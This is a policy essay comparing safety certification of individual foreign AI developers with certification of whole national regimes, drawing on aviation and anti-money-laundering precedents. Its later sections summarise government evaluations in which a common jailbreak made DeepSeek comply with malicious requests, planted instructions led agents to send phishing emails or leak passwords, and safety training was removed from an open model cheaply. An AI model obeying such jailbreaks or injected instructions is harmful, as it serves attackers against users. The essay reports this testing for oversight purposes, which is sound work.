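# Certifying individual foreign AI developers versus whole national regimes

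## What is being certified: a model, a developer or a government

Safety certification of foreign AI is a way for a country to decide which foreign companies may sell or offer AI models and services in its market. This permission is called market access. A single country can attach safety conditions to it, and so can a club, a group of states that share safety rules and give better market access to those that meet them. The conditions matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted only five to ten such firms in the United States.

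An authority that sets conditions for foreign AI developers can judge each developer separately or judge the regime of the country that oversees them. Under developer certification, it decides about one company based on its practices, its models or both. Under a regime finding, it officially decides that another country's rules and oversight are good enough for all the developers under them, which admits that country's whole industry at once. No regime finding for AI appears to be in operation anywhere, so much of the evidence on this choice comes from other fields, such as aviation, drug inspection and data protection.

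### Why a market would set conditions at all

The usual argument starts from the fact that AI harms can cross borders. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that many models are available to anyone online, that phishing campaigns can target people in any country, and that someone could release a biological agent far from where an AI system helped design it. A country that regulates only its own companies leaves its residents exposed to harm from foreign companies' AI.

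Another argument is that if safety work costs money and foreign rivals skip it, domestic firms come under pressure to skip it too, and governments may relax their rules to help them. Trager and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and they expect firms under strict rules to lobby for the same rules everywhere. They propose making market access conditional, so that lax developers lose customers. This argument deserves some suspicion, since a government could also use it to justify sheltering its own AI industry.

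Any such condition also governs only what people inside the market buy and use. It does not directly stop an attacker in a third country from using an uncertified model against targets inside the market. For protection against such attacks, the importing country depends on the developer wanting access to the market enough to change how it builds its models for everyone.

### Withholding a service that arrives over the internet

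Customs officers can't hold a chatbot that runs in a data centre abroad the way they can hold a container at a port, so a government has to work through app stores, network operators or the developer itself.

Indonesia and Malaysia both blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 over sexualised images. Indonesia let the service resume after about three weeks, "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", as The Jakarta Post reported in *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The company had given the ministry a written commitment with concrete steps. Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks, citing new safeguards that it did not describe. So a block can get a large developer to negotiate, even outside its biggest market. The cases show less about safety, because outsiders could not tell from either announcement whether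 the fixes worked.

Italy had more difficulty with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, a year earlier. *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a statement from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, records an urgent order for two Chinese companies to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, reported that it still worked for some users who had already installed it and that the web version remained accessible. Such blocks probably affect businesses, which need contracts and invoices, more than individuals.

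The most reliable way to cut off access to a model is for its developer to turn it off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce told the American developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everybody. International users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. That order came from the developer's home government, and an importing country cannot count on the same compliance. The case does show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from a market within days, and that the withdrawal can affect users the order did not cover, although sorting users by location, as Indonesia and Malaysia needed, is easier than sorting them by nationality.

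### What downloadable weights do to these rules

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, so there is no longer a service to suspend. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can patch it or withdraw it from distribution when a hazard is discovered, whereas open weights spread quickly and irreversibly.

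The safeguards do not reliably stay with the file either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Even if an authority has carefully tested the published version, audited the company that made it and approved of the government that supervises the company, none of that binds someone who alters the file afterwards.

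Very large open-weight models are a little easier to control. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), and it recommends running it on sixty-four or more specialised chips. Most users of such a model will rent access from a cloud host, and a government can require the host to check customers, keep logs and limit use. Woodward and Rogoyski take this argument from an open letter by an association of start-ups, which had an interest in making open weights look governable, but the hardware requirement is real. A foreign state or a well-funded criminal group could still buy the chips.

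Open models are also capable enough to matter. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government test in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

Access rules work best on developers that sell hosted services. If a developer gives its weights away, an importing country has leverage over it mainly before the release, and only if the developer wants to sell something else there.

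### Three objects of judgment

An authority that certifies a *model* relies on model evaluation, which tests what the model can do or tends to do. The authority can vouch only that a specific version, set up in a specific way, did not do certain dangerous things when particular testers tried to make it do them.

That leaves out a good deal. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the same model often performs better when it gets more computing time to think about a question, and that developers now combine several models with other software. They also show that a threshold based on size can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have escaped a California bill that covered models by the amount of computing used to train them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing,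 argues that such tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now ask for.

An authority that certifies a *developer* decides whether the company as a whole, rather than a single model, operates to a stated standard. It relies on an audit, an independent check of the company's practices and records against stated criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for auditing at the company level, warning that auditors can be right about the model they examined and wrong about the company. The public product may be well guarded while an internal research model has broader permissions and weaker controls. Or the product may be secure while the servers that store the weights are not, and a thief who takes the weights gets them without the safeguards. The European Union's AI Act, which puts duties on companies that supply AI models wherever those companies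 are based, is closer to this approach than to certifying a national regime.

Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of AI companies still get only the access an ordinary user has. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They set out four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

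A regime finding is about a government. Trager and colleagues treat the choice between monitoring firms and monitoring jurisdictions as a key distinction, and their proposal for an International AI Organization favors monitoring jurisdictions. Aviation already works partly this way. For countries whose airlines fly to the United States, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, which examines "a country's ability, not the ability of individual air carriers", to meet international standards. Assessors look at factors such as a country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors, its surveillance of airlines and its record of resolving safety concerns. A good result means that a competent regulator is watching the airlines, not that the FAA has examined any particular airline and found it safe.

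The comparison with AI holds on that point, but aviation assessors measure countries against detailed standards that governments agreed long ago, and AI has no equivalent body of rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what an assessor might look for. It grades countries on questions such as whether the law requires an outside assessment before certain AI systems go into use, whether supervision continues after deployment, and whether an authority has published conclusions about specific systems. These criteria mostly record whether an institution exists. It is harder to find out from abroad whether that institution would catch a careless developer.

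### Two errors and four invented developers

The importing country has to decide its default treatment of developers without a certificate before anyone can count mistakes. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, would shut uncertified jurisdictions out of valuable trade or have them "otherwise suffer negative consequences". Exclusion is the severe option. Milder ones include a charge, similar to carbon border charges on the emissions from producing imported goods, and stricter conditions like those Indonesia set for Grok. The example below assumes exclusion because it makes the errors easy to see.

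Certification can err by admitting an unsafe developer (a false acceptance) or shutting out a safe one (a false rejection). Suppose there are two exporting states, North and South. North has strong AI rules and enforces them. South is a weak-regime state, meaning its rules or enforcement would not earn a regime finding. Each state has one careful developer and one careless one.

| Developer | Home state | Practices | Regime finding | Perfect developer test |
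|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | South | Careful | Excluded (false rejection) | Admitted |
| B | South | Careless | Excluded | Excluded |
| C | North | Careful | Admitted | Admitted |
| D | North | Careless | Admitted (false acceptance) | Excluded |

Judging developers by their regime gets two of the four wrong, however strict or lenient the importing country is about governments. The country wrongly rejects A and C if it recognises neither state, and wrongly accepts B and D if it recognises both. A perfect test of each developer would get all four right.

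Nobody has a perfect test. Any real test has some chance *r* of failing a careful developer and some chance *f* of passing a careless one. With two developers of each sort, the expected number of errors is 2*r* + 2*f*. If both chances are 20 per cent (an illustration, like every number in this example), that comes to 0.8 errors, against two for the regime finding. If the errors are independent, the chance of sorting all four developers correctly is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If both chances are 40 per cent, the expected number of errors rises to 1.6. At 50 per cent, the test is no more accurate than a coin toss, and the expected number of errors is two, the same as for the regime finding.

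The example makes developer testing look better than it should because it gives both states the same mixture of careful and careless companies. The importing country therefore learns nothing from where a developer comes from, and any test that provides some information is more useful. In practice, countries with strong oversight would hopefully also have more careful companies.

Suppose instead that each state has ten developers, of which nine are careful in North and two in South. The regime finding now makes three errors in twenty, because it accepts North's one careless developer and rejects South's two careful ones. A developer test that errs 20 per cent of the time makes four on average, with more false acceptances (1.8 against 1) and slightly more false rejections (2.2 against 2). The two designs make the same number of errors on average when the test errs 15 per cent of the time. Whether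 a developer test is accurate enough therefore depends on how well nationality already predicts which developers are careful.

Counting both kinds of error equally is another simplification. A country that fears a catastrophe may accept several false rejections to avoid one false acceptance, and with a developer test it can make that trade by raising the pass mark. But *f* may be hard to lower, because a careless company has every reason to look careful during an audit, and deception is what auditors are currently least able to rule out.

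### The questions that decide between them

Accuracy therefore depends on how often a developer test is wrong and how closely a developer's conduct follows the quality of its government's oversight. Someone would have to measure both. The example also leaves out costs and anything that happens over time.

The cost of certification depends partly on how many reviews it requires. One review of North's regulator covers C, D and any company founded there next year, whereas each developer needs its own audit and another when its systems change. But there are so few frontier developers that reviewing regulators instead may save less than it does for airlines.

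The example also assumes that each developer's level of care is fixed, but incentives could change it. North's regulator might force D to improve, and accepting D would then no longer be a mistake. Certifying A individually would reward it for staying careful, but might also ease the pressure on South's government to fix its rules, since South's best company would already have access to the market it wanted.

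State interference could stop A's certificate from staying true. South's government could forbid A to open its records to foreign auditors, or order it to change a model after the auditors had left. Strong states can intervene too. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the US government published no criteria for its June 2026 order and at first made no exception for allies.

A regime finding is also unfair to A, which has done everything a safety rule could require of a company. It keeps A out because of laws that A did not write and may have no power to change, while it lets in D, a careless developer, because of a regulator that has not yet caught D.

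## Certifying the national regime

Trager and colleagues offer the most complete proposal for a regime finding in AI, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, "not firms or AI projects". It would therefore treat developers A and D just as the example does. They modelled the organization on bodies that already assess how governments oversee aviation, shipping and financial crime, so the idea can be checked against those bodies' records.

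### How the organization would work

The organization would write minimum standards together with national regulators, and each state would put them into its own law. Trager and colleagues sketch one version with three kinds of licence. A company would need the first to develop or deploy any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The threshold might be 10²⁴ operations, and regulators would adjust it as algorithms improve. Before training, the company would have to tell its regulator what data, hardware and procedures it planned to use, and either the company or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The second licence would cover the company itself and depend on factors such as its security and past compliance. The third would cover operators of large data centres, who could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers training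 frontier models.

Under a regime finding, someone in the developer's home country still evaluates models and checks companies, and the importing country relies on the results without repeating the work.

To earn a certificate, a state would need both the right laws and the "capacity to reliably enforce" them. The organization would assess that capacity, probably by checking whether the state's regulatory system achieves a list of defined outcomes.

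Certified states would then admit only AI products whose whole supply chain ran through certified jurisdictions, though trade law limits how they could do this. This goes much further than blocking a foreign chatbot. Taken literally, it would exclude an accounting program from a careful company in a certified state if the program contained a model from an uncertified state. Any company can build a model with downloadable weights into its own software, and a customs authority would have trouble detecting it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and say that export-control systems would have to develop further to handle it.

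Certified states could also refuse to export specialised chips and advanced models to uncertified ones. Governments already run joint export controls on missile, nuclear, chemical and biological technology, with a "no undercut" policy that makes it hard for a buyer refused by one member to find another that will sell. Certification would be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, since governments also restrict them for other reasons. The export condition matters because the import condition affects only developers who want foreign customers, while a government whose companies sell mainly at home might still want foreign chips.

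The last element is an optional rule that a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually hurts the punisher, while every country shares the benefit, so each government waits for another to act. Under this rule, enforcement would continue by default, and anyone who wanted to let in an uncertified country's products would have to push for a change to the international rules. Trager and colleagues warn that such an agreement is harder to launch, and that if a few key markets left, others might follow until only a weaker version survived, or none. Frontier AI is concentrated in so few countries that the departure of the United States alone might set this off.

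### Reasons to judge governments

One reason to certify the national regime rather than individual developers is secrecy. Inspectors who check a frontier developer thoroughly will probably learn about its algorithms and training methods, and if they work for an international body, rival governments may learn about them too. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover technological secrets. In their proposal, the domestic regulator inspects developers and acts as a "firewall", passing on only what the international body needs for its certification decision.

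Some secrets could leak anyway. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, its regulator might want to lower the threshold for licences, and explaining why would reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could consider a standard that a state recommends without a technical explanation, much as the IAEA considers intelligence without learning its source. They admit that unexplained advice may persuade fewer governments. The firewall also prevents foreign authorities from seeing what the domestic regulator missed.

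The secrecy argument also suits developers, who might well prefer one familiar regulator to several foreign ones, and two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. But the argument could be right, because a government that refuses to let foreigners inspect its leading AI company may still agree to an assessment of its own regulator.

Another reason to certify the national regime is that the home government can already fine a developer, take away its licence or prosecute its managers. An importing country can do little more than withdraw market access if the developer has no staff or property there. The home government can also act on harms that occur outside the importing country's market. If a model helps an attacker in a third country, for example, the developer's government can order changes to the model for all its users.

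Finally, judging governments gives them a reason to regulate. A whole industry loses if its government fails the assessment, so companies that would normally lobby against strict oversight may start asking for it. Mexico's experience with aviation ratings, described below, helps show how well this works.

### Monitoring companies as an optional service

Large states can build a capable AI regulator, but many smaller ones can't. Trager and colleagues would therefore let the organization monitor companies directly when their home government asks. The organization would do the technical work, and the government would impose any penalties. Full compliance would require the two to coordinate well enough that failures are fixed promptly. A small state would save the cost of building an agency, keeping it up to date and protecting its data, and its companies might enter foreign markets sooner.

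They support this with a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company. A notice saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift might be less credible. The comparison is a good argument for outside monitoring, but it also counts against relying on domestic regulators, since a government that oversees its own national champion is in a similar position to the building's owner.

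Some states might go further and make foreign monitoring of companies a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues list this option but warn that it would be controversial, because it applies one country's laws inside another, and that it could make the regime certificate "less desirable in itself". A government that pays for a serious regulator and still faces foreign audits gains less from the certificate than it expected.

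### From a good regulator to a safe developer

A regime finding supports a conclusion about a particular developer only by way of an inference:

1. The country's rules are adequate, so that a developer who follows them is safe enough.
2. The regulator has the staff, powers and information to notice when a developer breaks them.
3. The regulator acts on what it notices, so developers do follow the rules.
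4. Therefore a developer under this regulator is safe enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that an importing country is 90 per cent sure of each of the three premises, given the ones before it. It can then be about 73 per cent sure that all three hold (0.9³). If half of all developers would be safe even where a premise fails, its confidence that any one developer is safe rises to about 86 per cent. That might be acceptable for a single company, but a false premise is likely to be false for every developer in the country, so the importing country may admit several unsafe ones together. Audits of individual companies are less likely to all go wrong at once, unless the auditors tend to miss the same problems.

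Aviation is a good test of this inference because the FAA has been rating other governments' oversight since the 1990s. Trager and colleagues also cite the fall in accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better engines, navigation and training must account for much of that improvement, so the figures don't show how much assessing governments contributed.

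The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a country meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, rather than American rules. Those standards are a shared minimum, so a country can get the top rating with laxer rules than American airlines face. A country with strict AI rules would likewise have to accept laxer rules abroad if it relied on an international standard. AI has no such standard yet, and whoever writes one will lack the decades of accident investigations that aviation regulators can draw on.

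Most of the FAA's criteria concern the second premise. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* set out two ratings. Category 1 means that a country's regulator licenses and oversees airlines in line with ICAO standards, and Category 2 means that it does not. Any of five types of deficiency can put a country in Category 2. One is a lack of necessary laws or regulations, and the other four concern the regulator's ability to do its job.

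A regulator's capacity can also decline after an assessment. A policy notice in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, reported that assessment results were unreliable after two years unless the FAA had stayed in regular contact with the foreign regulator, for example because that country's airlines were flying to the United States. The notice would have removed inactive countries from the list after two years instead of four. The FAA suspended the policy in August 2024 after receiving questions about it, so the four-year rule remained in force. Even two years is a long time for AI, since a regulator that understood the leading models two years ago may not understand the current ones.

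Enforcement is harder to observe than either laws or staffing, because a regulator knows when assessors are coming. Mexico shows this too.

### What Mexico's downgrade meant for its airlines

The FAA moved Mexico from Category 1 to Category 2 in May 2021, after a reassessment that ran from October 2020 to February 2021. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer scrutiny, but could not add services or routes. US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names. If no Mexican airline had been flying to the United States at the time, none could have started.

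An airline from a country rated Category 2 can offer new services only with aircraft and crew leased from a properly supervised American airline, or from an airline that is based in a Category 1 country and already has permission to fly to the United States. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company in a country with a weak regulatory regime selling a service that runs on a model from a certified country.

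The downgrade applied to every Mexican airline whatever its own record, whereas European rules allow authorities to act against a single foreign airline. Travel Weekly's *FAA downgrades Mexico civil aviation authority's safety rating* quotes the president of Delta, an American airline, calling Aeromexico "incredibly safe" and blaming the Mexican regulator's procedures. Delta owned 49 per cent of Aeromexico, so he was not a neutral judge. Volaris, a Mexican budget airline, told customers in *Effects of the downgrade of Mexican aviation to Category 2* that the decision concerned the regulators, "not the airlines". It was right about what the FAA had assessed, but the downgrade still restricted the airlines, and Volaris said in another statement that it could not add new aircraft to its American operating permit.

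The FAA let Mexican airlines keep carrying passengers to American cities after it judged their regulator inadequate, so it evidently did not think the regulator's failure proved the airlines unsafe. Bad oversight removes a reason to trust an airline without showing that the airline is dangerous. An AI authority that excluded every developer in a country with weak regulation would be drawing a stronger conclusion than the FAA did about Mexico.

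Estimates of the airlines' losses vary widely. Mexico Business News' *Mexico's Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation* put them at about US$460 million, apparently as of 2022. In a June 2023 Reuters report, the head of Mexico's air transport chamber said they had passed $1 billion (Madry, 2023). Aeromexico had been unable to use newly delivered aircraft on US routes, while foreign airlines were free to expand.

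The evidence from market shares is more mixed. Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines* puts the Mexican airlines' share of traffic between the two countries at 26.5 per cent in May 2021, 21 per cent in March 2022 and 27.3 per cent in November 2023, two months after the rating returned. These figures are consistent with the downgrade hurting the airlines, but travel was also recovering from the pandemic. In the international figures that Mexico Business News cites, their share rose from 22.3 per cent in early 2021 to 24.6 per cent in early 2022. It had been 31.8 per cent in 2019, so it had already fallen sharply before the downgrade.

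Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then Mexico's president, said that the country had met its obligations and that American airlines stood to benefit. The downgrade did give American airlines a chance to expand, but that doesn't show that the FAA wanted to help them, and the later history of Mexico's audits makes the safety explanation more plausible. The FAA weakened its case by publishing few details of the deficiencies it had found, so outsiders could not tell how serious they were. A country with its own AI developers will face the same suspicion of favoring them when it makes a finding about a competitor's national regime.

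### Did the Mexican government improve?

Mexico regained its highest aviation safety rating with a lot of help. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) describes more than two years of joint work, during which the agency sent teams of experts to Mexico several times. The airline Volaris had promised customers that it would work with the authorities to regain the rating, as we would expect from an industry with access at stake if the argument about incentives is right.

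Madry reported that the FAA's last audit, in June 2023, had left three minor concerns, one of them about medical checks for aviation workers. The week after the auditors finished, the Mexican regulator announced that it would temporarily accept expired medical examinations, because only a handful of centres in the country offered the examinations and people in the industry had complained of delays. An assessment can miss a change like this by a few days. Mexico returned to Category 1 that September.

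Three years later the rating was in danger again. El Financiero's *EU evalúa de nuevo a la AFAC* (2026), published in August, linked the fear of a downgrade to budget cuts and too few qualified staff at the regulator. An American audit then found 21 deficiencies. The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) gave December as the deadline for fixing them, and El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reported that Mexico would keep Category 1 until a final ruling in February 2027. The government responded by promising the regulator a bigger budget and 100 new employees, according to Na’a's *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (2026).

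The threat of losing access seems to move money and staff to a regulator, but it is less clear that they stay there. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010 and restored its rating after only four months. El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026) reported an admission in December that failings in the audits had been recurring for 15 years, with American auditors due back on 16 December.

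Evidence from other countries is encouraging but hard to interpret. The FAA's first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators it examined. By 2022, according to the Federal Register notice, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1, as were 80 of the 84 entries on the FAA's April 2025 list. Many governments probably improved. But the FAA assesses a country only when one of its airlines wants to fly to the United States or share flights with an American airline, and it removes countries after years of inactivity, so the list is weighted towards governments that had a reason to pass. Russia and Venezuela, two of the four entries in Category 2, had little incentive in 2025 to seek more American routes.

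That is a problem for AI, because the governments whose oversight matters most have large home markets and the least need for anyone's approval. They are also rivals, so while the FAA could send experts to help Mexico fix its regulator, it is hard to imagine the United States and China doing that for each other's AI regulators. A freeze on new services, which sounds milder than exclusion, could also be harsher in AI than in aviation. An airline can go on flying the same aircraft for years, while a developer that could offer only its existing models would soon fall behind.

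### A respected regulator that missed a fault

Mexico's aviation regulator had known weaknesses. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more awkward case for regime findings because the FAA itself was the regulator that failed.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn about the aircraft did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Because of the deception, the manuals and training materials for American airlines did not mention MCAS.

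The aviation rules were detailed, and the FAA had more expertise than almost any other regulator and a long record of enforcement. If assessors had reviewed its staffing, procedures and legal powers in 2016, they would almost certainly have passed it. The second premise failed in one place, because the people who understood the software worked for Boeing. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, as American law allowed.

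The FAA was also slow to act. After the first 737 MAX crash, its analysts estimated that the design might cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. China grounded its 737 MAXs the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other countries had done so.

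The FAA's country ratings cover the oversight of airlines, whereas this failure was in the approval of an aircraft design, so the comparison isn't exact. But foreign authorities made the same kind of inference when they relied on that approval, much as drug regulators rely on one another's factory inspections. One regulator's mistake therefore affected airlines worldwide, which were flying nearly 400 of the aircraft by the second crash.

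AI regulators are likely to depend on companies at least as heavily as the FAA depended on Boeing. Trager and colleagues observe that a small number of private organizations hold most of the expertise needed to write AI standards. Judging Boeing directly might not have worked any better, though. Europe's aviation regulator issued its own approval of the 737 MAX but relied heavily on the FAA's work, and employees who misled the FAA could have misled foreign auditors as well. After the crashes, the European regulator reviewed the aircraft more independently before letting it return to service. The case is a reason for someone other than the home regulator to examine the riskiest parts of a product, whichever kind of certificate a country uses.

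### Separate marks for laws and results

A single rating like the FAA's combines the three premises, so an outsider cannot tell which of them the assessors doubted. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, partly separates them by giving each country two sets of ratings.

The FATF's first set of ratings covers its 40 recommendations and records whether a country has the laws and powers the recommendations require. The second set covers 11 outcomes, such as whether supervisors make banks manage their risks and whether prosecutors convict money launderers. A country with excellent laws that rarely convicts anyone would score well on the first set and badly on the second. The FATF also publishes "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak measures.

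Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI assessment could use outcomes in a similar way. They also cite the FATF as evidence that certifying jurisdictions works, since 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, compared with 36 per cent in 2012. That figure comes from the first set of marks, so it is evidence that governments will rewrite their laws under this sort of pressure, but not that there is less money laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering, and therefore the FATF's effectiveness, are hard to assess.

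Results would be harder to grade in AI than in banking. Banks produce a steady supply of suspicious transactions, investigations and court cases for assessors to examine, whereas a country may have only two or three frontier developers and no catastrophes. Assessors could learn very little about a regulator from a year without a disaster. They could look instead at how many problems the regulator found that developers had not reported themselves, and how quickly the developers fixed them. A low number might mean that the companies are careful or that the regulator is inattentive. To find out which, assessors would have to examine some of the developers directly, which the firewall is meant to prevent.

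## Certifying the individual developer

An authority that wants to know whether a developer is careful can examine that developer directly. Its assessors can test the developer's models, try to bypass their safeguards, inspect the security of the weights and read the company's internal records. Of these methods, governments have had the most practice at testing models, partly because they can do some of it without the developer's help.

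### What a model is able to do

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it solves. A safety authority runs one to learn how much harm the model could do, since a model that can't find flaws in software needs less protection against misuse by hackers. Testers need to send the model many requests through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach it. They also want a version with its safeguards switched off, because when a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it.

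The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the model on cloud chips without asking the company for anything. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had configured the model properly.

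To combine the results, CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reported ability on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. A model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty matches its ability. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 has about a 75 per cent chance of success and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

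CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about level with models only two months old. But DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 44 and 78. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that favoured its model, or trained on material resembling them. But the leading models now get nearly everything right on some public tests, especially in mathematics, so those tests no longer distinguish between them.

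Developers currently have a commercial reason to make their models look capable. If an authority imposed stricter conditions on more capable models, developers would have a reason to make them look weaker, and a certifier would have to worry about a company choosing tests that its model fails.

A second evaluation shows that hurried testing can produce narrow evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how they had to host K3, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. That benchmark contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which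 an attacker can run any code on the target machine, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed one attack on a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders, K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it a way in.

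A capability result for an open-weight model applies to a fixed file, although users may later get more out of that file with better tools or further training. A hosted model can change whenever its developer updates it. Foreign testers have the easiest access to open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. For a closed model, they depend on the developer for any access beyond what an ordinary customer gets.

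### Whether the safeguards hold

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block certain inputs and outputs. Testers attack the version that customers use, and they learn more if they can switch each filter on and off separately, since the model's safety may depend entirely on one of them.

The clearest published comparison between countries dates from September 2025, when CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's training. The American models complied with 8 per cent. CAISI also tested agents, programs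 that use a model to carry out tasks such as handling email, by planting malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or passed on users' passwords.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain gaps that wide, so the tests seem to show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker at the time. They are weaker evidence of how the American models would fare against a more determined attacker. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that UK AISI's testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried, though the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between one generation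 of models and the next. An authority therefore can't certify that a safeguard is unbreakable. It would have to base its pass mark on the effort needed to break the safeguard, such as the number of hours a skilled team takes.

A foreign developer might also doubt that the examiner is neutral. In the September 2025 announcement, the US Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evaluation also covered prices and whether the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and CAISI later measured the same kind of political alignment in another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. A government may care about propaganda, but a developer's bias doesn't show whether it is careful. However, CAISI's later work doesn't look like a campaign against Chinese models. In 2025 it found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35 per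 cent less, but in 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Test results for safeguards go out of date faster than those for capabilities. A company can change a filter in an afternoon, and someone may publish a new jailbreak the day after the test. For an open-weight model, the results apply only to users who leave the safeguards in place. K3's safeguards did little even when left in place, since they didn't stop the model from attempting cyber attacks in the joint evaluation.

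### How well the company protects its weights

To judge whether a thief could copy a chatbot, assessors have to see the company's security plans, talk to its engineers, find out who can reach the weights and perhaps try to break in. They cannot learn this by questioning the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues note that research secrets have been stolen from at least two frontier AI companies, and they suspect there are many other cases unknown to outsiders.

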